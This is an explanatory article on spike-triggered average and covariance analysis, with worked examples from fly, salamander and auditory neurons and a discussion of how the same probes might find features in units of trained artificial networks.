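# Spike-triggered covariance and the search for nonlinear features in neurons and trained networks

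## Probing an unknown system with random inputs

Spike-triggered covariance is a statistical method for finding which aspects of a stimulus affect a neuron's firing. An experimenter presents a long run of random stimuli, selects those that came just before a spike (a brief electrical pulse from the neuron), and compares their spread with that of all the stimuli. A difference along some direction is evidence that the cell responds to the stimulus feature in that direction. Neuroscientists first used the method on a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly and have since applied it to the retina, the visual cortex and the auditory forebrain of songbirds. The older spike-triggered average, which came from research on hearing, compares means instead of spreads. Neither method requires knowledge of the cell's internal wiring, so in principle both would work just as well on an artificial neural network.

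The older way to study a sensory cell is to choose the stimuli by hand. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, describes a 1959 study in which Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve. They asked which property of a stimulus drove a fibre most strongly, and which changes barely affected its response. Tuning curves make this approach more systematic. The experimenter varies one or two quantities, such as the pitch of a tone, and plots the firing rate. Both methods work only if the experimenter has thought of the right quantity to vary.

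### Inputs as points in a space

Dividing a stretch of sound into short time bins and listing the energy in each gives a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per bin. An image becomes a vector in the same way, with one number per pixel. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) uses an example with eight pixels over six time steps, which makes 48 numbers. A direction in such a space is a pattern of change in which some entries rise, some fall and the others stay the same.

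Nobody can try every input. Even if each of the 48 numbers took only two values, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, and testing them all at a hundred per second would take about 89,000 years. Real stimuli take even more numbers to describe. For the fly's motion-sensitive cell, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2005), in *Features and dimensions*, count at least 50 relevant time points at each of two places in the image, or at least 100 numbers. They conclude that no reasonable experiment could characterise the response if it were an arbitrary function of all of them.

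Random inputs remove the need to guess which directions matter to the cell. Each input varies every entry at once, so a run of tens of thousands tests every direction a little, including ones nobody would have thought to try. The experimenter also chooses the distribution of the inputs and knows it exactly, so any systematic difference between the inputs that preceded spikes and the rest must come from the cell. Schwartz and colleagues picture two clouds of points, one for all inputs and one for those that preceded a spike, and the task is to describe how they differ. The results are still limited to the chosen space of inputs. For example, an experiment with grey images will reveal nothing about how the cell responds to colour.

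In 48 dimensions a full description of the difference between two clouds is still out of reach, and some assumption has to shrink the problem. The usual one is the linear-nonlinear model. It first projects the input x on a few fixed directions k₁, …, kₘ, which means multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of k and adding up the products. Each projection measures how much of one pattern the input contains. A function φ, of almost any shape, then turns these few numbers into the probability of a spike:

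P(spike | x) = φ(k₁·x, k₂·x, …, kₘ·x)

Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, use the term "relevant subspace" for the space spanned by the directions k₁, …, kₘ. Patterns at right angles to this subspace are irrelevant, meaning that adding one to an input does not change the probability of a spike. The model is useful when m is much smaller than the number of entries in x. In the classic account of motion detection in the fly, the input has a hundred or more dimensions, but the probability of a spike depends on only four projections.

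The assumption fails if a response depends on so many directions that no small subspace captures it. The model also leaves out the effect of a neuron's own recent spikes on its response.

### Linear and second-order preference

For example, a sound might have only two time bins, with energies x₁ and x₂ measured from their averages, so that +1 means louder than usual and −1 means quieter. Cell A fires when x₁ is positive. Cell B fires when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

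| x₁ | x₂ | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | fires | fires |
| +1 | −1 | fires | silent |
| −1 | +1 | silent | silent |
| −1 | −1 | silent | fires |

The average of the inputs that made cell A fire is (1, 0), which is louder than usual at the first moment and as loud as usual at the second. This preference is linear because a single projection, here x₁, raises the response when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. The two inputs that made cell B fire, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), cancel. Their average is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four inputs, so by this measure cell B has no preference.

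The preference of cell B appears in the spread. The variance of an entry is its average squared distance from the mean. Among cell B's inputs each entry has variance 1, the same as among all inputs, so looking at the entries one at a time finds nothing either. The covariance of two entries is the average product of their distances from their means. Over all four inputs the products +1, −1, −1 and +1 cancel to 0. Over cell B's two inputs the covariance is 1. A covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

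- all inputs: [1, 0; 0, 1]
- inputs that made cell B fire: [1, 1; 1, 1]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) A covariance matrix gives the variance along any direction, including directions that mix the entries. Along the sum direction, (0.71, 0.71), cell B's two inputs project to +1.41 and −1.41, so the variance is 2. Along the difference direction, (0.71, −0.71), both project to 0, so the variance is 0. All four inputs together have variance 1 along either direction. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the perpendicular axes of the ellipse that fits the cloud, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. For cell B, the eigenvectors are the sum direction, with eigenvalue 2, and the difference direction, with eigenvalue 0.

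Some algebra explains why these two directions turn up. Agreement in sign means that the product x₁x₂ is positive, and

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The product of two inputs increases with the square of their sum and decreases with the square of their difference, so the sign of either doesn't matter. The sum and the difference are both quadratic features, which are input directions whose squared projections raise or lower the response. This dependence on squared projections is called second-order preference.

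No weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce cell B's responses. Suppose the cell fired exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reached some threshold θ. To fire at (+1, +1) and at (−1, −1), both w₁ + w₂ and its negative would have to reach θ, so θ could not be above zero. To stay silent at the other two inputs, both w₁ − w₂ and its negative would have to be below θ, so θ would have to be above zero. Dehghani gives the same argument for the opposite rule, "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two inputs is on. A more elaborate φ can make a single projection work on these four points by firing when the sum is far from zero in either direction. This fails with continuous energies, because the inputs (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same sum but only the first makes cell B fire. Every other single projection has the same problem, so the relevant subspace of cell B is the whole plane.

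Real cells of this kind exist. When Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck showed a fly moving stripes and averaged the stimuli that preceded spikes, they found nothing statistically significant. Swapping light and dark doesn't change the motion, so each stimulus that drives the cell has an opposite that drives it equally well. Schwartz and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated visual cortex cell that adds the squares of two projections. With 50,000 random stimuli and 4,298 spikes, the average showed no structure, but the variance was well above the rest along two directions, which matches the number of projections the cell uses.

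### White noise and whitening

The standard choice of random input is Gaussian white noise, for which the experimenter draws every entry independently from the same bell curve. The cloud of inputs is then round, with the same spread in every direction. Samengo and Gollisch show that, with such inputs, those that preceded spikes have the same distribution as all inputs along any direction at right angles to the relevant subspace. Apart from chance fluctuations, the spread can therefore change only along directions that lie at least partly inside that subspace.

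With Gaussian white noise of variance 1, the inputs that make cell B fire have variance 1.64 along the sum and 0.36 along the difference (1 plus and minus 2/π). The contrast is milder than on the four points but easy to detect. If cell A fires whenever x₁ is above zero, the average of x₁ over the inputs that make it fire shifts to 0.80, and the variance falls to 0.36 because those inputs come only from the upper half of the bell curve. A linear preference can therefore change the covariance too, so a changed variance alone does not prove that a preference is second-order.

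Most sounds and images are very different from white noise because neighbouring moments and pixels tend to be correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The inputs then form a long ellipse, with variance 1.8 along the sum and 0.2 along the difference. Even if the cell fired at random, someone who looked only at the inputs before spikes would find a large variance along the sum and might mistake it for a preference. Whitening removes this stretch by dividing the projection on each eigenvector by its standard deviation, here 1.34 and 0.45. The full set of inputs then has variance 1 in every direction, so any stretch that remains in the inputs before spikes is due to the cell. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck point out that inputs can be Gaussian without being white. Whitening turns such inputs into white noise. Whitening other inputs removes the correlations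 but can leave subtler dependences, which may produce spurious directions in the covariance.

### Units, and three meanings of "feature"

A trained artificial network is also a function from vectors to numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard layer, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, often one that replaces negative values with zero. "Unit" here means any one scalar output of a network, whether it comes from a hidden neuron or is a class score, such as the number an image classifier computes for "dog". From here on, "neuron" alone means a biological cell.

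A unit in the first layer of a simple network is a linear-nonlinear model with a single direction, and its weights give that direction. A deeper unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units. The unit may depend on many directions in the original input in a complicated way, and its weights do not show which ones. Someone studying a deep unit is therefore in much the same position as a neuroscientist studying a neuron, except that the unit produces a continuous value instead of spikes.

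Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural study of a network, which uses only pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines its activations and parameters. Feeding random inputs to a network and recording one hidden unit falls somewhere between the two, because it measures an internal value without examining how the network computes it. Here, a black-box probe means one that uses only the inputs and the chosen unit's outputs, without weights or gradients. Such a probe cannot distinguish between different networks that compute the same function. According to Dehghani, McCulloch and Pitts had already shown in 1943 that different networks of their idealised neurons can do this.

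The target of the search is usually called a "feature", a word that causes confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four parts of a network that researchers call features: a single hidden neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary of activation patterns, and a node in a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people also use the word for properties of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle, the internal part that carries information, and the content, the thing in the world that the information is about.

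Anyone who studies a system through its inputs has to distinguish three meanings of "feature". A feature may be a direction in input space, like the first time bin for cell A, or a subspace, like the plane of the two bins for cell B. It may also be a property that a person would recognise and name, which for cell B might be "the sound stayed on the same side of its usual loudness".

The first two differ once more than one direction matters. Describing cell B by x₁ and x₂ predicts the same spikes as describing it by their sum and difference. More generally, Schwartz and colleagues note that any invertible remixing of the directions, with φ adjusted to match, gives an equivalent model, so the recovered directions are not necessarily the ones the neuron uses. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck go further and call the search for "the" filters of such a cell meaningless. *Causality is Key for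 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses "identify" to mean recovering something up to a stated class of equivalents, and here the class contains every set of directions that spans the same subspace.

An example from hearing shows most clearly how a subspace can differ from a meaningful property. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, take the raw sound pressure as the input and compare two kinds of auditory neuron. One kind fires at a particular point in each cycle of a tone, and a single direction can describe it. The other responds to the power in a band of frequencies, regardless of the point in the cycle. A person would call that power a single feature. In their model of this second neuron, however, the covariance method finds two directions if the neuron averages the power over a short time, and many if it averages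 over a long time, most of them shifted copies of the same filter. They describe this as a conflict between a "single feature" and a "single dimension".

Suppose the only evidence about a unit in a trained network is a list of inputs drawn from a known distribution and the value the unit returned for each. Can statistics computed from that list recover a direction, a subspace or a property that is meaningful to people? If so, what conditions must the inputs, the unit's response function and the number of samples meet?

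## How the spike-triggered average and covariance are computed

The spike-triggered average and covariance come from work on neurons, whose output at each moment is either a spike or nothing. Both can be computed with a few lines of linear algebra, but interpreting them takes more care, and it helps to practise on imaginary cells with preferred stimuli chosen in advance.

### The spike-triggered average

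In *Selectivity for Multiple Stimulus Features in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006) recorded from 59 ganglion cells in pieces of salamander retina. These neurons carry signals out of the eye. The stimulus was a uniform light whose brightness changed 120 or 180 times a second, with each new value drawn from a bell curve. They defined an input as the last 100 brightness values, which cover a little over half a second at the faster rate. For every spike, they found the input that preceded it. After a few hours of recording, they had all the inputs for each cell and the much smaller set that preceded its spikes.

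The spike-triggered average, or STA, is the mean of the inputs that preceded spikes, minus the mean of all inputs. With N spikes, and xₙ for the input before the n-th spike,

a = (1/N) Σ xₙ − x̄

where x̄ is the mean of all inputs. If a cell fires twice in one time step, that input counts twice. Experimenters usually shift the inputs so that x̄ is zero, and the formulas below assume this. For the salamander cells, a is a curve that gives the average brightness at each moment before a spike, relative to the overall average.

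De Boer and Kuyper published the spike-triggered average (STA) in 1968, in their research on hearing, under the name "triggered correlation". It is now usually called reverse correlation because the analysis works backwards from the response to the stimulus. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck point out that the early auditory work was so useful because the method can find the direction a cell responds to without assuming that the cell is linear. If a cell projects Gaussian inputs onto a single direction k and then applies any function to the result, the STA points along k, unless a symmetry makes the average zero.

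### The spike-triggered covariance

The spike-triggered covariance, or STC, uses products of pairs of entries:

C_spike = 1/(N − 1) Σ (xₙ − a)(xₙ − a)ᵀ

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a square table of all the pairwise products, so the 100-entry inputs of the salamander experiment give a 100 × 100 matrix. The same calculation over all inputs gives C_all. Subtracting leaves the part that has to do with spikes:

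ΔC = C_spike − C_all

The last step is to find the eigenvectors of ΔC. Each is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the change in variance along that direction. For cell B, which fired when two time bins had the same sign, the four-point example gives ΔC = [0, 1; 1, 0]. Its eigenvalues are +1 along the sum of the two bins and −1 along the difference. Some researchers don't subtract C_all and use the eigenvalues of C_spike instead. If the full set of inputs has variance 1 in every direction, this adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

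In a real experiment, most eigenvalues of ΔC are only close to zero, because a finite sample of inputs never has exactly the right variance. The eigenvectors to keep are those whose eigenvalues lie clearly outside this scatter, which can be identified with resampling tests. Fairhall and colleagues kept between two and six eigenvectors per cell. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck described their moving stripes with 200 numbers and collected about 8,000 spikes from the fly's motion-sensitive neuron. Four eigenvalues stood out from the other 196, in agreement with the four projections in the classic account of motion detection.

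According to the same two authors, Bryant and Segundo were probably the first to consider covariance matrices of this kind, in a study of neurons that responded to injected current. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek (1988) introduced the approach for the fly's neuron in *Real-time performance of a movement-sensitive neuron in the blowfly visual system*, to estimate how much information spikes carry about the stimulus. At first, the small number of nonzero eigenvalues was useful only because it made the estimates more reliable with limited data. The two authors write that they needed roughly another ten years to realise it implied that the probability of a spike depends on only a few projections of the stimulus. Fairhall and colleagues cite Brenner and others (2000) for the subtraction of C_all.

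When the inputs are Gaussian but correlated, the raw eigenvectors of ΔC are blurred versions of the directions that affect the response. Multiplying each eigenvector by the inverse of C_all removes the blur, and the same correction works for the STA. Whitening the inputs first gives the same subspace. Both methods amplify noise along directions in which the inputs varied little, and the fly filters became visibly noisy when Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck applied the correction.

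### Why irrelevant directions drop out

The method works because, with Gaussian inputs, directions that don't affect the response keep their variance. The proof is short. Split each input x into the part u that lies inside the relevant subspace and the part v at right angles to it. In the linear-nonlinear model the probability of a spike depends only on u, so we can write it as φ(u). Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the inputs that preceded spikes:

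p(x | spike) = p(x) φ(u) / P(spike)

For Gaussian white noise, u and v are independent, so p(x) is the product p(u) p(v). Therefore

p(x | spike) = [p(u) φ(u) / P(spike)] × p(v)

Selecting the inputs that preceded spikes changes the distribution of u but not p(v), so the mean along any irrelevant direction is still 0 and the variance is still 1. The relevant and irrelevant parts also remain independent, so their covariance is zero. ΔC therefore maps every irrelevant direction to zero. If the relevant subspace has m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues of ΔC are nonzero, and their eigenvectors lie in that subspace, as does the STA. When m is 1, the subspace is a line, which is why the STA recovers k for a cell with one filter.

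The argument holds for any φ, even a discontinuous one. It relies on the Gaussian distribution of the inputs, which makes u and v independent. If the inputs all lay on a circle instead, a large value along one direction would force a small value along the other, so selecting for the first would change the variance of the second.

The number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the number of relevant projections. It can be smaller because some functions φ leave the variance along a relevant direction at exactly 1. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, write that the two numbers are equal, which omits a condition that Paninski (2003) includes in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*. He proves that with Gaussian inputs the covariance estimate converges to the whole relevant subspace as data accumulate, provided that spikes change the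 variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. An outlying eigenvalue is therefore good evidence that a direction matters, while an eigenvalue near zero is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

The proof also assumes that a spike depends on the input alone. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall tested a case where this assumption fails, a simple simulated neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It accumulates current as a voltage, which leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets to zero. Between spikes, only one projection of the input matters, a sum of past current with weights that decay exponentially into the past. But each reset erases the effect of all earlier current, so the effective filter depends on the time since the last spike. As they added spikes to the analysis, more and more eigenvalues became distinguishable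 from noise, and none of the eigenvectors matched the exponential filter.

They recovered the filter by using only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence and then setting aside the eigenvectors that the silence had produced. This left two eigenvectors, both concentrated just before the spike. One was the exponential filter, and the other reflected the requirement that the voltage cross the threshold from below. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck took a similar precaution with the fly, using only spikes that came after a gap of about 40 milliseconds or more. A unit in a feedforward network does not have this problem because it computes each output from only the current input.

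### Three cases with exact answers

Let w be a direction of length 1 and let z = w·x be the projection of the input on it. With Gaussian white noise of variance 1, z follows the standard bell curve. The average of z² is then 1, the average of z⁴ is 3, and the average of any odd power is 0. An input that produces twice the firing rate turns up twice as often among the inputs before spikes. If r(x) is the firing rate and E means the average over all inputs, then the average of any quantity g(x) over the inputs before spikes is

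E[r(x) g(x)] / E[r(x)]

Suppose first that the firing rate is proportional to z². The mean of z before spikes is E[z³]/E[z²] = 0, so the STA is zero. The variance of z before spikes is E[z⁴]/E[z²] = 3. Inputs with z near zero almost never cause a spike, so the inputs that do cause spikes form two clusters, one at positive z and one at negative z. The variance stays at 1 in every direction perpendicular to w, so ΔC has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 3 − 1 = 2, with eigenvector w.

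Dehghani ran a simulation with 120,000 random inputs and measured how well each statistic lined up with the true filter, on a scale where 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle. For a simulated cell with a linear preference, the STA scored 0.990. For a cell whose firing depended on the square of the projection, the STA scored 0.061 and the leading direction of the covariance scored 0.989. The 0.061 is sampling noise, because the exact average for this cell is zero and has no direction. Dehghani notes that someone who had computed only the average could have mistaken the method's failure for a lack of selectivity in the cell.

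Now let the rate be proportional to exp(−z²/2), which peaks at z = 0. The bell curve for z has the same form, so their product is proportional to exp(−z²), a bell curve with variance 1/2. The STA is zero, as before, and ΔC has one nonzero eigenvalue, −1/2, along w.

Neuroscientists call a direction with increased variance excitatory and one with reduced variance suppressive. The names fit the two cases so far, because a large projection of either sign makes a spike more likely when the rate grows as z² and less likely when it falls as exp(−z²/2). Variance cannot be negative, so with inputs of variance 1 no eigenvalue of ΔC can be lower than −1. The eigenvalues have no upper limit. For instance, a rate proportional to z⁴ gives a variance of 5, and so an eigenvalue of 4.

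In the third case the rate is the sum of two squares, z₁² + z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are projections on two perpendicular directions. The variance along the first is

E[z₁² (z₁² + z₂²)] / E[z₁² + z₂²] = (3 + 1)/2 = 2

and the variance along the second is the same. The covariance between them is zero, so the variance is 2 along every direction in their plane, and the eigenvectors can be any perpendicular pair in it.

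| Firing rate proportional to | STA | Variance before spikes | Nonzero eigenvalues of ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 0 | 3 along w | +2 |
| exp(−z²/2) | 0 | 1/2 along w | −1/2 |
| z₁² + z₂² | 0 | 2 along both directions | +1, +1 |

The two eigenvalues in the last row add up to the single eigenvalue in the first. The same calculation for a sum of m squares gives each direction a variance of 1 + 2/m, so the total increase is always 2, split equally among the directions. With ten squares, the variance along each is only 1.2. A cell like the auditory neuron that averages sound power over a long time has many such directions, and each would be hard to tell from noise.

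### Suppression in the retina

Suppressive directions got less attention than excitatory ones until Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli (2002), in *Characterizing neural gain control using spike-triggered covariance*, set out to find them. Gain control is the tendency of a neuron to become less responsive when the stimulus is strong. They modelled it with a fraction:

P(spike | x) = ⌊k₀·x⌋² / (σ² + Σ wₙ (kₙ·x)²)

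The brackets around k₀·x replace negative values with zero, so the numerator grows only when the input resembles k₀. The denominator grows when the input has a large positive or negative projection on any of the directions kₙ. The weights wₙ set the strength of each direction's contribution, and σ² keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

One simulation used a model cell whose response depended on a filter k₀ and several suppressive directions. Each input had 324 entries, covering 18 positions at 18 time steps. From 600,000 inputs and about 37,000 spikes, the spike-triggered average gave a good estimate of k₀. Five eigenvalues of the spike-triggered covariance were significantly lower than the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned approximately the same subspace as the model's suppressive directions.

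Four low eigenvalues also appeared in a recording from a salamander ganglion cell, and two appeared in a macaque recording. The salamander result is based on 623 spikes for inputs with 60 entries, or about ten spikes per dimension. The light in that experiment had only two brightness levels, so the Gaussian proof doesn't strictly apply. The macaque result is more convincing, at least on sample size, because it uses more than 36,000 spikes. In both cases the authors checked the interpretation by plotting the stimuli along the recovered directions. For the salamander cell, the stimuli that preceded spikes formed an ellipse narrow along the suppressive direction.

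The analysis cannot establish where the suppression comes from. Other neurons could supply it, but so could chemical adjustments inside the cell.

### What to do with the average

The formula for C_spike above subtracts the STA from every input. Other analyses treat the STA differently. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck leave it in when they derive the method, and use the average of the raw products xₙxₙᵀ. Schwartz and colleagues project it out, which means removing from every input its component along the STA:

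x′ = x − (x·a) a / |a|²

Some researchers project the STA out of the inputs, compute the covariance of what remains, and report the STA as a separate direction. The projected inputs have no variance along the STA, so one eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is zero and has to be ignored.

Samengo and Gollisch show that these conventions generally lead to the same relevant subspace. The STA lies inside that subspace, so subtracting or removing it does not affect the irrelevant directions. In their example, a cell fires when the projection on k₁ is large and the projection on k₂ is far from zero on either side. With 5,000 simulated spikes, subtracting the STA gave k₁ a low eigenvalue and k₂ a high one. Without the subtraction, both eigenvalues were high, but the eigenvectors were the same.

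An individual direction can still show up under one convention but not another. The next table gives exact values for four cells whose responses depend on a single projection z, again with Gaussian inputs of variance 1.

| Firing rate | STA along w | Variance (STA subtracted) | Mean square (STA left in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant if z > 0, otherwise zero | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1 |
| proportional to exp(z) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
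| proportional to z² if z > 0, otherwise zero | 1.60 | 0.45 | 3 |
| proportional to z² | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An irrelevant direction would give a value of 1 in each of the last two columns. The first cell has the same preference as cell A, and its direction can't be detected from the covariance if the STA stays in. With the exponential rate, the direction can't be detected if the STA is subtracted, because multiplying a bell curve by exp(z) shifts it by 1 without changing its width. Samengo and Gollisch mention this exponential case and recommend the usual remedy of including the STA in the estimated subspace regardless of the eigenvalues. That works for every row of the table, because the only cell with a zero STA has a large change in variance.

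The third row shows that the labels "excitatory" and "suppressive" can be ambiguous. The cell fires more as z increases, and only a negative projection suppresses it. The usual rule would call its direction suppressive if the STA is subtracted, because the variance along it is then reduced, but excitatory if the STA is left in. Projecting the STA out avoids this ambiguity. When Schwartz and colleagues simulated this cell with 50,000 inputs and 1,891 spikes, they found the direction from the average alone, and the remaining eigenvalues showed only random scatter around 1. They describe the labels as crude, since one filter can both drive a cell and contribute to its gain control.

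The STA can also differ from the filter that drives the cell. Suppose that one suppressive direction in the gain-control model is not orthogonal to k₀. Two inputs with the same projection on k₀ that lie equally far from it on opposite sides are equally common, but the one nearer the suppressive direction causes fewer spikes. The STA therefore tilts away from that direction. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli used this to explain why the STA of a salamander cell had a different shape at low contrast (8.5%) than at high contrast (34%). Their fitted model reproduced the change with a single fixed k₀. The tilted STA still lies inside the relevant subspace, so the subspace is correct even when the STA differs from k₀.

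### Relation to Wiener kernels

Reverse correlation also has an older justification, which treats the cell as an unknown function and approximates it by a polynomial. Norbert Wiener's version arranges the terms so that they are uncorrelated with one another when the input is white noise. Up to second order it is

r(x) = r₀ + Σᵢ K₁(i) xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ K₂(i,j) (xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ) + …

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The coefficients K₁ and K₂ are the first and second Wiener kernels. K₁ gives the effect of each input entry separately, and K₂ the effect of each pair. With Gaussian white noise of variance 1, both follow directly from the spike-triggered statistics:

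- r₀ is the mean firing rate
- K₁ = r₀ a
- K₂ = r₀ (ΔC + aaᵀ)

The first kernel is therefore the STA multiplied by the mean rate. The second is the change in covariance, computed without subtracting the STA, multiplied by the same rate. For the cell whose rate is r₀z², ΔC is 2wwᵀ and a is zero, so K₂ = 2r₀wwᵀ. Substituting this into the expansion gives r₀ + r₀(z² − 1) = r₀z², the cell's exact rate.

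The second-order expansion is inaccurate for the suppressive cell with rate exp(−z²/2), where r₀ is 0.71 and the expansion is 0.88 − 0.18z². The error is tolerable at z = 0, where the expansion gives 0.88 instead of 1, but beyond z = 2.24 it gives a negative firing rate. More terms would improve the fit, but the amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of terms, and experimenters can rarely measure more than the first few.

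Marmarelis and McCann had already applied Wiener's method to the fly, using two independently flickering spots of light. They found that the first-order kernel, K₁, contributed almost nothing and that the second-order kernel, K₂, had the form predicted by the classic account of motion detection. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck accept this result but deny that it tested the account, because a second-order kernel can describe only a quadratic response, not higher-order terms.

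The covariance method uses nearly the same matrix for a different purpose. Instead of taking the matrix as a description of the response, it takes only the subspace from it and then measures φ separately. If s stands for the projections on the directions found, Bayes' rule gives

φ(s) = P(spike) × p(s | spike) / p(s)

To estimate how the firing rate depends on a projection, one divides the histogram of projections before spikes by the histogram of all projections, then multiplies by the mean rate. For the suppressive cell, the first histogram approaches a bell curve of variance 1/2 and the second a bell curve of variance 1. The ratio of these curves, multiplied by the mean rate, is exp(−z²/2). Schwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the Wiener approach allows any number of directions but restricts the shape of the response, while the covariance approach allows almost any shape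 but only a few directions.

The test case was another gain-control model, which no sum or difference of squares can reproduce because it involves division. With 250,000 inputs and 30,444 spikes, the STA and two eigenvectors with low eigenvalues spanned approximately the right subspace. In a histogram over the STA and one suppressive direction, the firing rate rose along the STA and fell as the stimulus moved either way from zero along the suppressive direction.

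Histograms work for one or two directions. With more, the number of bins grows exponentially and most stay empty, so the experimenter needs a further assumption about the response. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck had four directions for the fly. In one plane of the subspace, the neuron fired more when two projections had opposite signs and less when the signs agreed, the reverse of cell B's rule. This suggested multiplying the projections in pairs and combining the two products into one number, as the classic account does. The firing rate varied by a factor of about 100 with that number. Dividing the number by a constant plus a measure of the contrast between neighbouring parts of the image increased this to a factor of nearly 1,000.

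## What the method has shown in auditory neurons

The auditory nerve carries signals from the ear to the brainstem. They then pass through the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, and the thalamus before reaching the auditory cortex. Neurons near the ear respond well to Gaussian noise, so the proof behind the covariance method applies and the results are fairly easy to interpret. Neurons higher up tend to respond weakly to noise, so experimenters use more structured sounds, which make it harder to separate a neuron's preferences from the structure of the sound.

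### The auditory nerve

Each fibre of the auditory nerve is most sensitive to one frequency. A fibre tuned to 500 Hz tends to fire at the same point in every cycle, so the waveforms before its spikes line up and the STA is a brief oscillation at 500 Hz. Above a few thousand hertz, spikes are no longer synchronized to individual cycles. The waveforms before spikes then have every possible phase, so they cancel in the average and the STA shows only noise. Fibres tuned to these frequencies still follow the sound's envelope, the slower rise and fall of its strength. Rajan and Bialek model such a neuron as a filter, then a weak nonlinearity, then a second filter that passes only slow changes.

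The response to the envelope appears in the second-order Wiener kernel, for the same reason that a sum of two squares appears in the covariance. Take two filters, g(τ) cos ωτ and g(τ) sin ωτ, where τ is the time before a spike, ω sets the frequency and g is a smooth window. The squares of the two projections add up to the power at that frequency inside the window, whatever the phase of the wave. If a fibre's firing rate is proportional to this power, the kernel's entry for the times τ₁ and τ₂ is proportional to

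g(τ₁) g(τ₂) cos ω(τ₁ − τ₂)

The cosine depends only on the difference between the two times, so the matrix has stripes parallel to its diagonal, one cycle apart. A fibre that used only the first filter would give

½ g(τ₁) g(τ₂) [cos ω(τ₁ − τ₂) + cos ω(τ₁ + τ₂)]

where the second cosine adds stripes at right angles to the diagonal. The direction of the stripes therefore separates locking to the envelope from locking to individual cycles.

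Henry, Kale and Heinz (2014), in *Noise-induced hearing loss increases the temporal precision of complex envelope coding*, used this to study damaged hearing in chinchillas. They played broadband Gaussian noise to anaesthetised animals until they had about 20,000 spikes from each fibre. Each input was the last 10.2 milliseconds of the sound wave, divided into 512 steps, which gives about 39 spikes per dimension. For fibres tuned below 3 kHz, the input was twice as long, with 1,024 steps and about 20 spikes per dimension. They used a Fourier transform to separate the two sets of stripes and kept only those parallel to the diagonal. They then took the leading eigenvector and traced its outline to recover the window g. The eigenvector's direction in the plane of the two filters does not matter, because every mixture of the sine and the cosine has an outline of the same shape. In one healthy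 fibre, the window covered sound that arrived 2.5 to 5 milliseconds before the spike.

Researchers compared 143 fibres from 10 healthy animals with 122 fibres from 11 animals that had earlier heard very loud noise. The damaged fibres had shorter windows and followed envelope changes that were 20 to 25% faster. They also responded 0.4 milliseconds sooner, and those tuned to between 1 and 2 kHz had an envelope response about 50% stronger. Earlier experiments with regularly modulated tones had found the stronger response but not the gain in precision. The comparison is complicated by the damaged fibres' lower sensitivity, because the noise used to test them was about 20 decibels louder on average to compensate.

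### One covariance matrix per frequency in the midbrain

In the inferior colliculus, the second-order kernel can help researchers build models. *Challenging One Model With Many Stimuli* describes how to split one neuron's kernel into excitation and inhibition, then uses the centres of the two regions in a model circuit. In a broader survey, *Nonlinear response properties in the inferior colliculus*, Lyzwa, Chen and colleagues (2020) analysed 178 neurons from five anaesthetised cats.

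Their stimulus was the dynamic moving ripple, which Escabí and Schreiner had introduced in 2002 and which most of the cat experiments below also use. It starts with several hundred steady tones, here 659 of them spread over 5.8 octaves. The loudness of the tones rises and falls along the frequency axis like a wave, and the wave drifts over time. At a position X on the frequency axis, measured in octaves, the level in decibels relative to the middle of its range is

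S(X, t) = 15 sin(2πΩ(t)X + Φ(t))

Ω is the number of peaks per octave and varies between 0 and 4. Φ is the accumulated drift, which can grow by as many as 500 peaks a second. Both the peak spacing and the drift speed change slowly, at most about three times a second. The sound covers modulations common in speech and animal calls, and it drives midbrain neurons well.

Lyzwa and colleagues played a ten-minute ripple twice. They computed the STA across all frequencies, which gives the neuron's spectrotemporal receptive field, the usual description of its preferences over frequency and time. For the second-order analysis, they divided the frequency axis into 220 channels and computed a separate covariance matrix for each. Each matrix was based on the channel's level over the 50 milliseconds before every spike, about 100 numbers per spike.

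Using separate matrices greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. One matrix has about 5,050 distinct entries, while a joint matrix for all channels and times would have about 242 million. Each neuron fired around a thousand spikes or more, far too few to estimate the joint matrix.

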